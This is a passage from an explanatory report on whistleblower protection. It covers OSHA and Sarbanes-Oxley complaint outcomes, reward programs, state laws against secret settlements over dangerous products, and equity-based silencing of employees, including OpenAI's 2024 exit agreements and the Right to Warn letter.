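| Food safety law | 376 | 2 (0.5%) | 73 (19%) | 233 | 61 | 7 |

OSHA upheld the largest share of complaints under the oldest and weakest laws. The numbers are small, and employees with strong cases under the later laws may have gone to court instead, which the environmental laws don't allow. Still, if the later laws' easier burden of proof made a big difference to OSHA's investigators, the agency would probably have upheld a larger share of complaints under those laws.

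As of May 2026, OSHA's statistics page had no outcomes later than 2023, but the agency's 2027 budget request gives some newer totals. In fiscal 2025 OSHA received 14,125 complaints of all kinds and opened cases on 3,352, fewer than a quarter. Many of the rest belonged with other agencies. Pending investigations were 151 days old on average, although the environmental rules call for findings within 30 days. OSHA has proposed cutting its whistleblower staff from 114 to 76 and moving cases under every law except the workplace safety one to a new Office of Civil Rights. Investigators there might know even less about chemicals than OSHA's do, and they would handle the environmental cases.

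Some dismissals probably reflect poor investigations. In 2010 the Labor Department's inspector general found 80% of OSHA's whistleblower investigations inadequate, according to an advocacy group's press release, *Inspector General Rips OSHA Whistleblower Program* (Common Dreams, 2010). Investigators had often skipped basic steps such as interviewing witnesses.

### Why Sarbanes-Oxley complaints failed

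*Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by the law professor Richard Moberly, is the most thorough study of why employees lose. It examined all of the more than 700 decisions that OSHA and the Labor Department's administrative law judges made on Sarbanes-Oxley complaints in roughly the law's first three years. OSHA found for the employee in only 13 of the 361 cases it decided (3.6%), and the judges in 6 of 93 (6.5%), under a law that supporters had called the most important whistleblower protection in the world. In fiscal 2006, just after the study period, OSHA decided another 159 cases and no employee won.

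Most employees lost before anyone decided whether their employer had retaliated. Legal and procedural objections accounted for two-thirds of the losses at OSHA and 95% of those before the judges. A third of the employees who lost before a judge had missed the deadline, which was then 90 days. Others lost because they worked for a privately held subsidiary of a listed company, which the judges said the law did not cover, or because they had reported fraud in general rather than fraud against shareholders.

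Moberly also concluded that OSHA misapplied the burden of proof. Employees won 10.7% of the time when OSHA considered whether the disclosure had led to the employer's action, compared with 55.6% when the judges applied the same test. The judges ruled for only six employees in total, so their figure rests on very few cases, and employees with weak cases may not have appealed. Moberly suggested that OSHA's regulations and tight budget had contributed to the gap.

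In 2010 Congress doubled the filing deadline and extended coverage to subsidiaries, fixing two of the problems Moberly had identified. Between 2018 and 2023, OSHA upheld 1.9% of the Sarbanes-Oxley complaints that it either upheld or dismissed, about half the rate Moberly found, which suggests that those two problems were not the main obstacles to winning. The share of complaints that settled rose from 12% to 19%, so the longer deadline may have helped employees negotiate.

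### What a low success rate can show

A whistleblower law can work well even if almost everyone who files a complaint under it loses. Suppose that 100 companies each want to fire a whistleblower, and the law deters 90 of them. The other ten fire theirs because they have a good excuse, and nine of those companies win the resulting cases. Employees would then win only 10% of cases under a law that had saved 90 jobs.

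Filing a complaint with OSHA is free and doesn't require a lawyer, so people with weak cases have little reason not to file one. Employers have good reason to settle the strong cases. Moberly warned that readers could infer little from his win rates about how much retaliation or whistleblowing was occurring. He also couldn't tell whether settlements were worth much to employees, because the Department of Labor would not release the amounts.

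Surveys offer a rough check on whether the laws deter retaliation. In a 2011 survey of US workers, 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said they had suffered for it, according to CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers*. Among workers who saw wrongdoing and didn't report it, 46% gave fear of retaliation as a reason. Together with the survey's other figures, this means about 7% of all workers had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet at least partly out of fear.

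Researchers who study people already known as whistleblowers find much more retaliation. In a 1999 study by the sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe, around two-thirds of whistleblowers said they had lost their jobs or been forced to retire. Dyck and colleagues, who studied how large corporate frauds came to light, found that 82% of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names said they had been fired, pushed out or given very different work. Many said, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't". The 82% figure covers fewer than twenty people, and the whistleblowers who suffer most are the most likely to appear in newspapers. Even so, the laws seem to deter retaliation least when the disclosure is most damaging and whistleblowers most need protection.

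### What makes employees speak

A better way to judge a protection is to see whether more people speak up once they have it. Dyck and colleagues tried this with Sarbanes-Oxley. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, removed small companies and claims that looked frivolous, and were left with 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news articles per case to find who had first exposed it. Employees accounted for 17%, and the researchers found no evidence that the new protections had raised that share, though their data ended only about two years after the law passed.

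Protecting employees' income seems to have had more effect. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly but don't change anyone's legal rights. After benefits rose, employees made more complaints to the regulator about workplace safety. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints can't all have been baseless. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations, as one would expect if fear of losing income had kept people quiet.

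Employees may also stay silent because they doubt that anyone will act. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, tested whether OSHA's announcements of its enforcement actions led more employees to report. Tips from employees at similar workplaces rose significantly, according to a summary by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*. Press releases cost little compared with most other ways of encouraging whistleblowers.

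The evidence on confidentiality agreements is newer and more relevant to people like Jeffrey Wigand. About 57% of US employees were definitely or probably bound by such an agreement in 2017. After the #MeToo movement exposed how companies had used these agreements to hide sexual harassment, several states banned using them to conceal unlawful conduct at work but still let companies protect trade secrets.

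Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied the laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois, using millions of reviews that employees had posted on the website Glassdoor. Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from the institute where Sojourner works, gives the main results:

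- Average employer ratings fell by about 6%, mostly because companies with low ratings got even lower ones.
- Mentions of harassment rose by 24%.
- Reviewers wrote about 8% more about their employers' faults and no more about their good points.
- Reviewers became less likely to hide details of who they were.

#MeToo probably encouraged people to speak about harassment everywhere, whatever their contracts said. But negative information increased most in industries where confidentiality agreements were common, which suggests that the laws made a difference of their own. An earlier version by Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) also found a rise in work-related complaints to federal agencies.

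Complaints to a regulator matter more for hazards than online reviews do. Cheng, Li and Yang found in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* that whistleblowers prompted significantly more OSHA inspections in states that limited non-disclosure agreements. More of what employees knew also seems to have reached the press. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* that news about the affected companies increased and became more negative, especially on legal issues and social responsibility. Share prices also reacted more strongly to this news, so investors apparently found it informative.

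There is some evidence that workplaces also became safer. deHaan and colleagues looked at 13 states that limited the agreements between 2018 and 2020, and compared each company's sites there with its sites in other states. Injuries and safety violations fell at the affected sites. The drop in violations is stronger evidence if inspections were increasing at the same time, because inspectors who visit more often normally find more violations. However, the study is an early draft, and the pandemic disrupted workplaces in the same years. Leaving out 2020 did not change the researchers' main result, but that result was about how quickly companies filled vacancies, not about injuries.

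Chen, Ma and Zhang, in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, found that limiting the agreements also had a harmful effect. Using data on more than 50,000 US startups, they found that the companies hired about 8% fewer women after the reforms. The drop was concentrated among junior women and in small or male-dominated companies. Apparently, some employers avoided hiring people who might have something to complain about. A chemical company could respond similarly by letting fewer scientists see its toxicology data.

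### Paying whistleblowers

Most whistleblower laws at best restore what the employee has lost. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the US government can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These rewards are mainly available in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as healthcare. Dyck and colleagues used this difference between industries to test whether money makes employees more likely to report fraud.

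Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those in other industries. The researchers considered whether healthcare employees might be more sensitive to wrongdoing because their industry is regulated, but employees in regulated industries in general were no more likely to expose fraud. They also considered whether healthcare companies had fewer layers of management, which would make it easier for staff to see what executives were doing. The difference remained after they adjusted for this. Healthcare workers could differ in some way that nobody measured, but rewards are the most plausible explanation.

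Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, had a cleaner test because they could compare the same law before and after appeals court decisions raised the rewards whistleblowers could expect. After the decisions, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the suits.

The rewards are usually much smaller than the famous ones. Three whistleblowers in Dyck and colleagues' sample collected $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waiting five to ten years. But *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, studied up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act and put the expected payment at about $140,000. That would have replaced less than six months of Wigand's salary at Brown & Williamson.

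#### How the SEC calculates awards

In 2010 Congress extended whistleblower rewards to securities fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, pays people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. The award is between 10% and 30% of the money the government collects. If the SEC fines a company $20 million but collects only $15 million, the whistleblower gets between $1.5 million and $4.5 million.

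The SEC chooses the percentage, paying more to people who provided especially useful information, kept helping with the case or used the company's internal reporting system. It pays less to people who took part in the fraud or waited unreasonably long to report it. Without the reduction for delay, an employee could profit by letting a fraud grow. The money comes from a fund filled by penalties, so it does not reduce what defrauded investors receive.

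By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, including nearly $279 million to one person in 2023. The awards show that the agency finds some tips very valuable, but not how many recipients would have come forward without the money.

#### False claims and opportunists

Rewards could attract people who exaggerate or make things up. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them. It gave awards to 47 people that year. Plausible accusations from thousands of different people would take investigators much longer to check than thousands of tips from one person, which they can easily set aside.

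Dyck and colleagues found that frivolous lawsuits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere, and concluded that rewards had not encouraged them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they counted shareholder lawsuits that a judge dismissed or that settled for under $3 million. A nurse who falsely accused a hospital under the False Claims Act would not appear in those figures unless the hospital's shareholders also sued. The court decisions that Dey and colleagues studied provide better evidence. The government joined a larger share of the lawsuits when rewards were bigger, and it should have joined a smaller share if bigger rewards had mainly attracted bad claims.

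Unfounded claims can be a problem even when whistleblowers are offered no rewards. In a laboratory experiment, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) found that protecting whistleblowers led to more reports of misbehaviour, but that some of the reports had no merit. The participants who played prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, which undid part of the benefit. Real prosecutors can demand documents before deciding whether to believe someone, so the effect may be smaller outside the laboratory.

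#### Whether payment damages credibility

Tobacco companies used payments to whistleblowers to attack their credibility. Brown & Williamson called Wigand a mercenary because CBS had paid him $12,000, and Merrell Williams would have been a poor witness after accepting a house and a boat from Richard Scruggs. A witness who stands to collect 30% of a fine has a much larger stake in the outcome than either man had.

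The usual reply is that the SEC pays only after it wins, and it can rarely win on the whistleblower's word alone. Investigators use a good tip to work out which documents to demand, then use those documents to prove the case. The whistleblower may never have to testify, and can stay anonymous by filing through a lawyer. Whistleblowers without a reward often have money at stake too. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 29% of the named employees were involved in wrongful dismissal suits. Glenn Evers was also in such a suit when he spoke about DuPont's food packaging.

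Refusing to pay whistleblowers doesn't keep opportunists away either. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to profit from what he knew by betting against its shares, but stopped when he realised this broke insider trading rules. He then approached a short seller, a plaintiffs' lawyer, a newspaper and the government, and got only a small consulting contract from the lawyer. A formal reward would have given him a reason to go first to the regulator.

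The objection is stronger when the whistleblower is the only source. Nobody else could confirm Wigand's account of what Thomas Sandefur had told him privately about nicotine. If Wigand had been due a share of a billion-dollar penalty, a jury might reasonably have doubted him.

### From fraud to safety hazards

Reporting fraud is easier to study and reward than reporting toxic hazards. When someone exposed a fraud in Dyck and colleagues' sample, the company's shares fell by an average of about 20% within two days, so the harm and its date are fairly clear. But researchers took decades to find good evidence that PFOS affected people's health.

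A reward tied to a penalty can work for a safety hazard if hiding the hazard is illegal. A 2015 law offers car industry employees who report serious safety defects or violations 10% to 30% of large penalties. In 2021 the US road safety regulator paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that Hyundai and Kia were too slow to recall cars with faulty engines.

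Chemical companies have a similar duty to report substantial risks to the EPA. If the SEC's formula had applied to DuPont's $10.25 million penalty for withholding data, an insider who reported it could have received about $1 million to $3.1 million. That might have persuaded someone at DuPont to send the EPA the 1981 study of pregnant workers. For 3M's penalty, the award would have been roughly $152,000 to $456,000. But the formula would not have helped an employee whose company had broken no rule, because there would have been no penalty to share.

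The research on unemployment benefits and confidentiality agreements should apply better to tobacco and chemical cases, since much of it already concerns safety. But an inspector can often confirm a missing guardrail in an afternoon, while Richard Purdy's estimate of the danger to seals and killer whales would have taken months to check, so more complaints like his might not lead to more enforcement. The state laws on confidentiality agreements also deal mainly with unlawful conduct, so they would do little to protect someone who revealed a hazard that broke no law.

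Income support can help whistleblowers even when the hazard is legal or no regulator ever collects a penalty. But most states cap unemployment benefits at several hundred dollars a week, and people who resign usually can't claim them. The benefits could make a real difference to a factory worker fired for complaining about fumes, but they would have replaced only a small part of Wigand's $300,000 salary. Purdy, who resigned, would probably have received nothing.

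## Laws against secret settlements over dangerous products

An injured customer can learn as much about a hazard as an employee, and a company can pay for the customer's silence too. Suppose a tyre bursts and the driver sues. Her lawyer obtains the manufacturer's test results in discovery, under a protective order. The manufacturer offers her a good sum to return the documents and never discuss the case. She has medical bills and no obligation to other drivers, so she accepts. When the same kind of tyre injures someone else, that person's lawyer has to gather the evidence all over again.

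The driver and the manufacturer both gain from this bargain. The Florida Senate's *Review of the Sunshine in Litigation Act* (2011) quotes the legal scholar Alan Garfield, who says the burden falls on people outside the contract whom the product has harmed or will harm.

### Sealed files, protective orders and private terms

The driver's settlement could involve three kinds of secrecy, which need different rules.

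A judge can seal documents filed with the court. The public normally has a right to see these documents, so in principle the judge needs a strong reason to seal them.

A protective order covers documents exchanged in discovery. Parties never file most of these documents in court, so the public has no general right to see them. In 1984 the US Supreme Court held in *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* that the First Amendment does not entitle a party to publish what it obtained under such an order. *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) lists the Dalkon Shield, General Motors' ignition switches and the painkiller OxyContin among the dangers that protective orders have hidden.

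Private confidentiality terms are part of the settlement contract, which a judge usually doesn't see. Someone who breaks a court order can be punished for contempt. But if someone breaks a private confidentiality term, the company has to bring a new lawsuit for breach of contract, as SC Lawyer (2004) explains.

### What the state laws cover

Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act of 1990, as published in the Florida Senate's *Miscellaneous Procedural Matters* (2024), forbids courts to issue any order that has the purpose or effect of concealing a "public hazard". Any part of a contract with that purpose or effect is void. A public hazard is something, such as a product or procedure, that "has caused and is likely to cause injury". Anyone substantially affected by the secrecy, including a journalist, can challenge it. If a company shows good cause for a review, the judge reads the disputed papers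 in private and releases only the parts necessary or useful to the public.

The Act's wording covers more than settlements, so it could arguably cancel part of an employee's confidentiality agreement. But the Florida Senate's review found that people rarely used it even against private settlements.

The Act has other limits. It doesn't cover a hazard that hasn't injured anyone yet. State courts have ruled that it doesn't apply to purely financial harm, and that nobody can invoke it until a company has obtained or requested a confidentiality order. In 1992, a federal court held that the Act was a procedural rule and didn't apply in federal cases. This limit is important because a manufacturer from another state can often move a lawsuit to federal court.

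Defence lawyers complain that the definition of a hazard is too broad, since almost any product has hurt someone and will do so again. Read literally, the definition covers ordinary products such as kitchen knives. Practitioners told the Florida Senate that the Act was meant for hidden defects that the manufacturer knows about, but its text isn't limited to them.

Texas adopted Rule 76a the same year. According to the Texas Supreme Court Advisory Committee's *Side-by-Side Comparison of Rule 76a* (2022), the rule presumes that court records are open. It counts unfiled settlements and discovery as court records if they concern matters with a "probable adverse effect upon the general public health or safety". A company that wants secrecy must post a public notice and argue its case at an open hearing, which any member of the public can join. It must show a specific and serious interest that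 clearly outweighs both the presumption of openness and any probable harm to public health. The rule lets the parties keep the settlement amount secret and exempts unfiled discovery in lawsuits that began as trade secret disputes.

The Texas rule doesn't require a past injury, but someone still has to persuade a judge that unfiled papers concern a probable danger before the presumption applies. In *General Tire, Inc. v. Kepple Ex Rel. Kepple*, the trial judge heard substantial testimony on whether a tyre maker's unfiled papers were court records, and then more on whether to seal them.

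Texas Supreme Court justices Gonzalez and Hecht (1990) thought the rule went too far. In their *Concurring and Dissenting Statement*, they accepted strict standards for papers a party chooses to file, but found the arguments for exposing other information much weaker. In 2022 the court's advisory committee considered a draft that would have presumed secrecy for trade secrets and for anything under a protective order or confidentiality agreement. An objector would have had to show that sealing was likely to harm public health or safety, which is hard to do without having read the papers. A law professor at Texas Tech University (2022) urged the committee to reject this part, partly because it conflicted with the federal presumption of public access.

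Under the Washington State Legislature's *Product liability/hazardous substance claims*, a 1994 statute, a court may enforce secrecy terms in a settlement over a dangerous product only if it finds that they are in the public interest. The judge must weigh the public's right to understand the risk against protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. But the statute expressly does not affect protective orders, so the most revealing documents can stay secret however the judge rules on the settlement. Challengers also take a financial risk, because the court may award legal costs to whichever side wins.

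The U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina has the narrowest of the four rules. Since November 2002 it has refused to seal any settlement agreement filed with it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal judges adopt rule banning secret settlements* (2002). When Honda asked to remove a settlement amount from a transcript, the court cited the rule and refused. Parties can avoid the rule by not filing their agreement. Zitrin pointed out in *The Laudable South Carolina Court Rules Must Be Broadened* that the rule also appears to allow private agreements to return or destroy unfiled documents.

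| Rule | Filed documents | Protective orders on unfiled documents | Private settlement terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | No order may hide a public hazard | Same | Void if they hide a public hazard |
| Texas | Presumed open | Presumed open if they concern a probable danger | Presumed open if they concern a probable danger, except the amount |
| Washington | Covers only secrecy terms in orders that end the case | Not covered | Need a public-interest finding |
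| South Carolina federal court | No sealing of settlement agreements | Not covered | Not covered |

### What Florida's Act would have released from DuPont's files

Robert Bilott sued DuPont over a farmer's dying cows and obtained the company's papers about PFOA. Those papers illustrate how a hazard exception might work if we suppose that the farm was in Florida, the case was in state court, and DuPont asked in early 2001 for an order keeping all of its papers secret.

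The judge would first have had to decide whether PFOA in the water was a public hazard. This would have been the hardest step, because the Act requires a past injury, and Bilott had much better evidence about cows than about people. But the Act doesn't say that the injury must be to a person. In a real Florida case against DuPont, the trial judge decided that a chemical that had allegedly harmed ornamental plants was a public hazard. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1995 because the judge had not held a hearing on the question, according to both Carlton Fields' *Time for a Legislative Overhaul of the Sunshine in Litigation Act* and the Florida Senate's review.

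If the judge had found a hazard, the papers would probably have divided as follows:

- **Released:** DuPont's measurements of PFOA in tap water near the plant, since residents could have used them to decide whether to drink it.
- **Released in part:** the 1981 study of pregnant workers. The public would have learned that PFOA crossed the placenta, but not the women's names or medical histories.
- **Kept secret:** manufacturing details for Teflon that had nothing to do with the hazard, along with prices and customer lists.
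- **Probably kept secret:** the amount of any settlement with the farmer, which would not have helped anyone avoid PFOA.
- **Unclear:** the company lawyers' advice about PFOA, because the Act doesn't mention lawyer-client privilege.

Texas's test would have been easier for Bilott to meet, because he would have had to show only a probable effect on public health. But his case was in federal court, where a judge would probably have applied neither state's rule.

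### How often courts seal evidence

The most reassuring evidence comes from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. In *Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court*, Reagan, Wheatman and colleagues (2004) looked at 288,846 civil cases that ended in 2001 or 2002 in 52 federal districts. They searched each available docket sheet, the court's list of everything filed in a case, for the word "seal", then read the full docket sheets of 2,262 promising cases and documents from 1,410. They found sealed settlement agreements in 1,270 cases, or 0.44%.

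The complaint was public in 97% of those cases, so anyone could read what the defendant had allegedly done. Where the researchers could see the terms, the seal generally hid only the settlement amount. Only 258 of the cases concerned defective products, and 175 of those came from two plane crashes.

The count is careful, but it reveals little about hidden hazards. Most settlement agreements are never filed, so the researchers could not count them. They also excluded cases in which the only sealed papers accompanied discovery motions or requests for judgment without a trial, though these papers are the most likely to contain a company's test results.

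Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) reported on the 115 biggest product liability cases that federal courts had consolidated over the previous 20 years. Judges let the parties seal information relevant to public health and safety in 55 of them (48%), according to Claims Journal (2019), which republished part of the Reuters series. The judges gave no explanation in 85% of the cases where they allowed this, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Court Secrecy in Drug Product Liability Cases* (2019).

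Reuters also reported that allegedly defective products had killed or seriously injured hundreds of thousands of people after judges let the parties seal evidence. That doesn't show that secrecy caused the injuries, since many people would have used the products even if the evidence had been public. Reuters's sealing figures don't contradict the Federal Judicial Center's, because Reuters counted sealed evidence in the largest product cases, while the Center counted sealed settlement agreements in all kinds of civil cases.

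Plaintiffs' lawyers often agree to secrecy. In Reuters' *How Plaintiff Lawyers Help Corporate America Keep Its Secrets* (2019), a woman named Lawlor, who spent years trying to expose evidence about the strength of roofs on General Motors vehicles, said these lawyers should have raised the alarm. But the lawyers' first duty is to a client who may badly need the money. Tougher federal standards for vehicle roofs took effect in 2016.

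The largest study, *[Sealed Document]* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2026), used machine learning and hand-coding to analyse the dockets of more than two million federal civil cases. It found that judges granted at least 90% of requests to seal. Most judges did not make the specific findings that the law requires, and those who cited a legal standard very often cited the wrong one. Among cases that reached a request for judgment without a trial, about 10% had at least one sealed document, according to ELS Blog's *Court-Sealed Documents* (2026). Lawyers may ask only when they have good reasons, which would explain the high approval rate, but judges can't know that without applying the right test.

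No study seems to have measured whether the Florida and Texas rules changed how many people sued, settled or obtained sealing orders in state courts. The Federal Judicial Center's figures allow a rough check for federal courts. In Florida's three districts, 0.47% of cases had sealed settlements, close to the national rate, as expected if the Act doesn't apply in federal court. South Carolina's rate was only 0.10%, but nearly all of those cases ended before its ban took effect, so judges there already sealed very few settlements. Districts that required good cause for sealing had a rate of 0.37%, compared with 0.45% elsewhere, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

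The best evidence about the Act's effect in Florida's state courts is what practitioners told the Senate in 2011. They said that lawyers did not often invoke the Act, and mostly in product cases, especially against car companies. Some thought it worked well. Lawyers may have had little need to invoke it because it led companies to stop asking for secrecy, or they may have ignored it. Nobody collected the statistics that would show which.

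### Arthur Miller's case for confidentiality

The best-known defence of confidentiality is a 1991 *Harvard Law Review* article by the law professor Arthur Miller, published while many states were considering laws like Florida's. Miller thought that a presumption of public access to everything produced in a lawsuit would take away discretion that judges needed.

One of his concerns was privacy. Discovery forces people to hand over information that nobody could otherwise demand, and a company could threaten to expose a plaintiff's embarrassing secrets to get a cheap settlement. This is a good argument against opening all discovery, but a weaker one against a hazard exception, because a court can usually release a safety finding without naming anyone. Even Levine (2019), who reported on sealing for the Reuters investigation, told Congress that there were legitimate reasons to protect medical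 records and real trade secrets.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with when the secret is the hazard, such as a toxic ingredient in a valuable recipe. Publication destroys the secret's value, and critics of Florida's Act argue that the state would then owe the company compensation. A lawyer who handled cases under the Act replied that courts could already order a company to produce trade secrets when the need was great enough. But showing a recipe to one opponent under a protective order harms the company much less than publishing it. As Wagner observed, most hazard information is of little use to competitors anyway.

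Confidentiality may also save a company money by keeping a settlement from attracting new claims. Without it, the company may offer the injured person less or go to trial. But a trial is expensive and even more public, so the company would still have good reasons to settle. Letting it keep the amount secret, as Texas does, also reduces its fear of new claims.

The last argument, the usual one for protective orders, is that secrecy makes companies more willing to hand over documents. Federal judge Kravitz (2009) gave its strongest version in his *Statement of the Honorable Mark R. Kravitz*. He said parties usually request a protective order before exchanging any documents, so the judge would have to look for evidence of danger in what could be millions of pages, without help from lawyers who had read them.

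A legislature could spare judges most of this reading by applying the hazard test later, when someone files a document or the case settles, because by then the lawyers know which papers matter. The public would have to wait longer. The tobacco companies fought discovery for years even when they had protective orders, so these orders don't guarantee cooperation.

According to *Judicial Miseducation From Litigation Secrecy* (Endo, 2026), scholars commonly argue that secrecy also makes it harder for the public to hold judges to account and weakens the laws that lawsuits are meant to enforce.

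### Federal bills and the proposals of 2025 and 2026

Members of Congress have introduced bills on the subject since the early 1990s, but Congress has never passed one. The 2009 version, H.R. 1508, covered protective orders and orders approving settlements. Before issuing one, a judge would have had to find that the order would not restrict disclosure of information relevant to public health or safety, or that the interest in secrecy outweighed the interest in disclosure. The order also could not have been broader than necessary.

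Kravitz opposed the bill on behalf of the committees that draft the federal courts' rules. He cited a 1996 study of 38,179 cases in three districts, which found requests for protective orders in only about 6% of cases. Personal injury cases made up about 9% of those in which a judge granted an order. He argued that the public could already learn of a danger from complaints and news reports.

Kravitz's figures show that a hazard rule would matter in only a small share of cases, but one case about a popular drug can concern millions of people. The small share also weakens his argument about the burden on judges, since Congress could limit the rule to personal injury cases. And a complaint contains only allegations, which a company can deny while the evidence stays secret.

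Kravitz said the committees would gladly consider any evidence that protective orders had become a problem. They have since considered a narrower change, stating in the rules that a protective order alone does not justify sealing a document filed in court. Public Justice and the American Association for Justice supported it in a joint letter, *Proposed Amendment to FRCP 5* (2025). But in December 2025, the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* said a subcommittee had found the change unnecessary, because people already widely understood that protective orders and sealing have different standards.

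The 2026 study of sealing orders is strong evidence against that conclusion, since judges who understood the difference would not cite the wrong standard so often. Engstrom, who co-wrote the study, has asked the committee for a uniform national standard based on the presumption of public access (*Rules Suggestion 26-CV-24*, 2026). Her centre at Stanford is also hiring a lawyer to challenge sealing requests, according to Reuters' *The quiet consensus fueling US court secrecy* (2026). The researchers want courts to pay the legal fees of outsiders whose challenges succeed. This could help considerably, because when both parties want secrecy, usually nobody opposes it before the judge.

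A stricter sealing standard would apply only to documents filed in court. A company that settled before anyone filed its test results could keep them secret with a protective order and a private contract, as it can now.

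## Severance, benefits and vested equity as payment for silence

A company can often enforce an employee's silence more easily than an injured customer's, because it may still control money the employee is counting on. If it has only a promise, it has to sue and prove that the former employee broke it, which draws more attention to whatever they said. If it controls the money, it can stop paying, and the employee then has to find a lawyer and sue for it.

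### Pay that a company can withhold

Most American employers don't have to offer severance pay, so they can attach conditions to it. If they pay in instalments, they can stop paying if the former employee speaks out. Health insurance gives them similar power over a family with large medical bills, as it did for Brown & Williamson with Jeffrey Wigand. But severance and insurance usually run out fairly soon.

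Vested equity, meaning shares or share-like units that an employee has already earned, can keep people quiet for much longer. Employees of a listed company such as Google can sell their shares on the stock market. Employees of a private company usually have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges and can restrict. A private company can therefore threaten to cancel the equity or block its sale.

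These threats can deter criticism even if a court would probably reject them. Suppose an employee leaves with $2 million in vested equity, and her contract lets the company cancel it if she criticises the company. She doubts that this is legal and puts her chance of losing the money at 5%. Her expected loss from speaking out is then $100,000, and she would probably earn nothing by it.

The average understates the deterrent if she owns little else. Say she has another $350,000, for a total of $2.35 million. Economists often assume that losing half of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. On that assumption, the 5% risk of being left with $350,000 makes her position worth only as much to her as a certain sum of:

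$2.35 million × (0.35 ÷ 2.35)^0.05 ≈ $2.14 million

She would give up about $213,000, more than twice the average loss, to be rid of the risk. Even if she were certain to win in court, she might have to spend $200,000 on lawyers and wait years for her money.

The company may never have to carry out its threat to cancel equity, because if everyone signs and stays quiet, it has nobody to punish. A record of no cancellations is therefore what one would expect if the threat works.

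### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI threatened to cancel former employees' equity and to block its sale. Company documents that Vox obtained in May 2024 required departing employees to sign a general release within 60 days or lose their vested units, which they had already earned. Signing a general release normally means giving up legal claims against an employer. OpenAI's release also came with a lifelong ban on criticising the company, and signers could not acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to Vox's first report, quoted on the blog of the programmer Willison.

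In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed. One who refused and sought legal advice received new papers saying he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. OpenAI could have excluded him from those offers and still truthfully said that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

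Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to develop AI responsibly. He refused to sign away his freedom to criticise the company, although TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million and he estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing OpenAI's secrets.

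Vox first reported on the agreements on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the threat to equity. Vox then published documents from April 2023, which Altman had signed, that gave the company broad power to cancel equity or block its sale. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day deadline.

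Executives sign many long documents, so the signatures don't prove that either man had read these passages. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about what he knew. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and the declaration was filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their non-disparagement clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exception probably mattered most for senior people, who can more easily negotiate a matching promise from the company. OpenAI made no firm commitment on tender offers, but it told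 Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it didn't expect this to change.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) credits media coverage for OpenAI's retreat and says the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. The timing supports this account, since OpenAI reversed itself within a week of the first report. But Kokotajlo's refusal mainly exposed how the company kept people quiet. Unlike Wigand's testimony, it did not reveal a specific hazard.

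### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter. Eleven of the thirteen were from OpenAI. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two who had left.

They wanted the freedom to criticise companies over risk without losing vested pay, and an anonymous way to report concerns to the company's board, regulators and an independent body with relevant expertise. Employees would also be free to raise concerns in public if they protected trade secrets.

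Their most controversial request was that companies not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signers accepted that employees should use an adequate anonymous channel first, once one existed. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, objected that leaks from AI companies could be dangerous and that the proposal gave each employee too much discretion. He also warned that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive discussions. That would be a serious problem, because employees can warn only about risks they know about.

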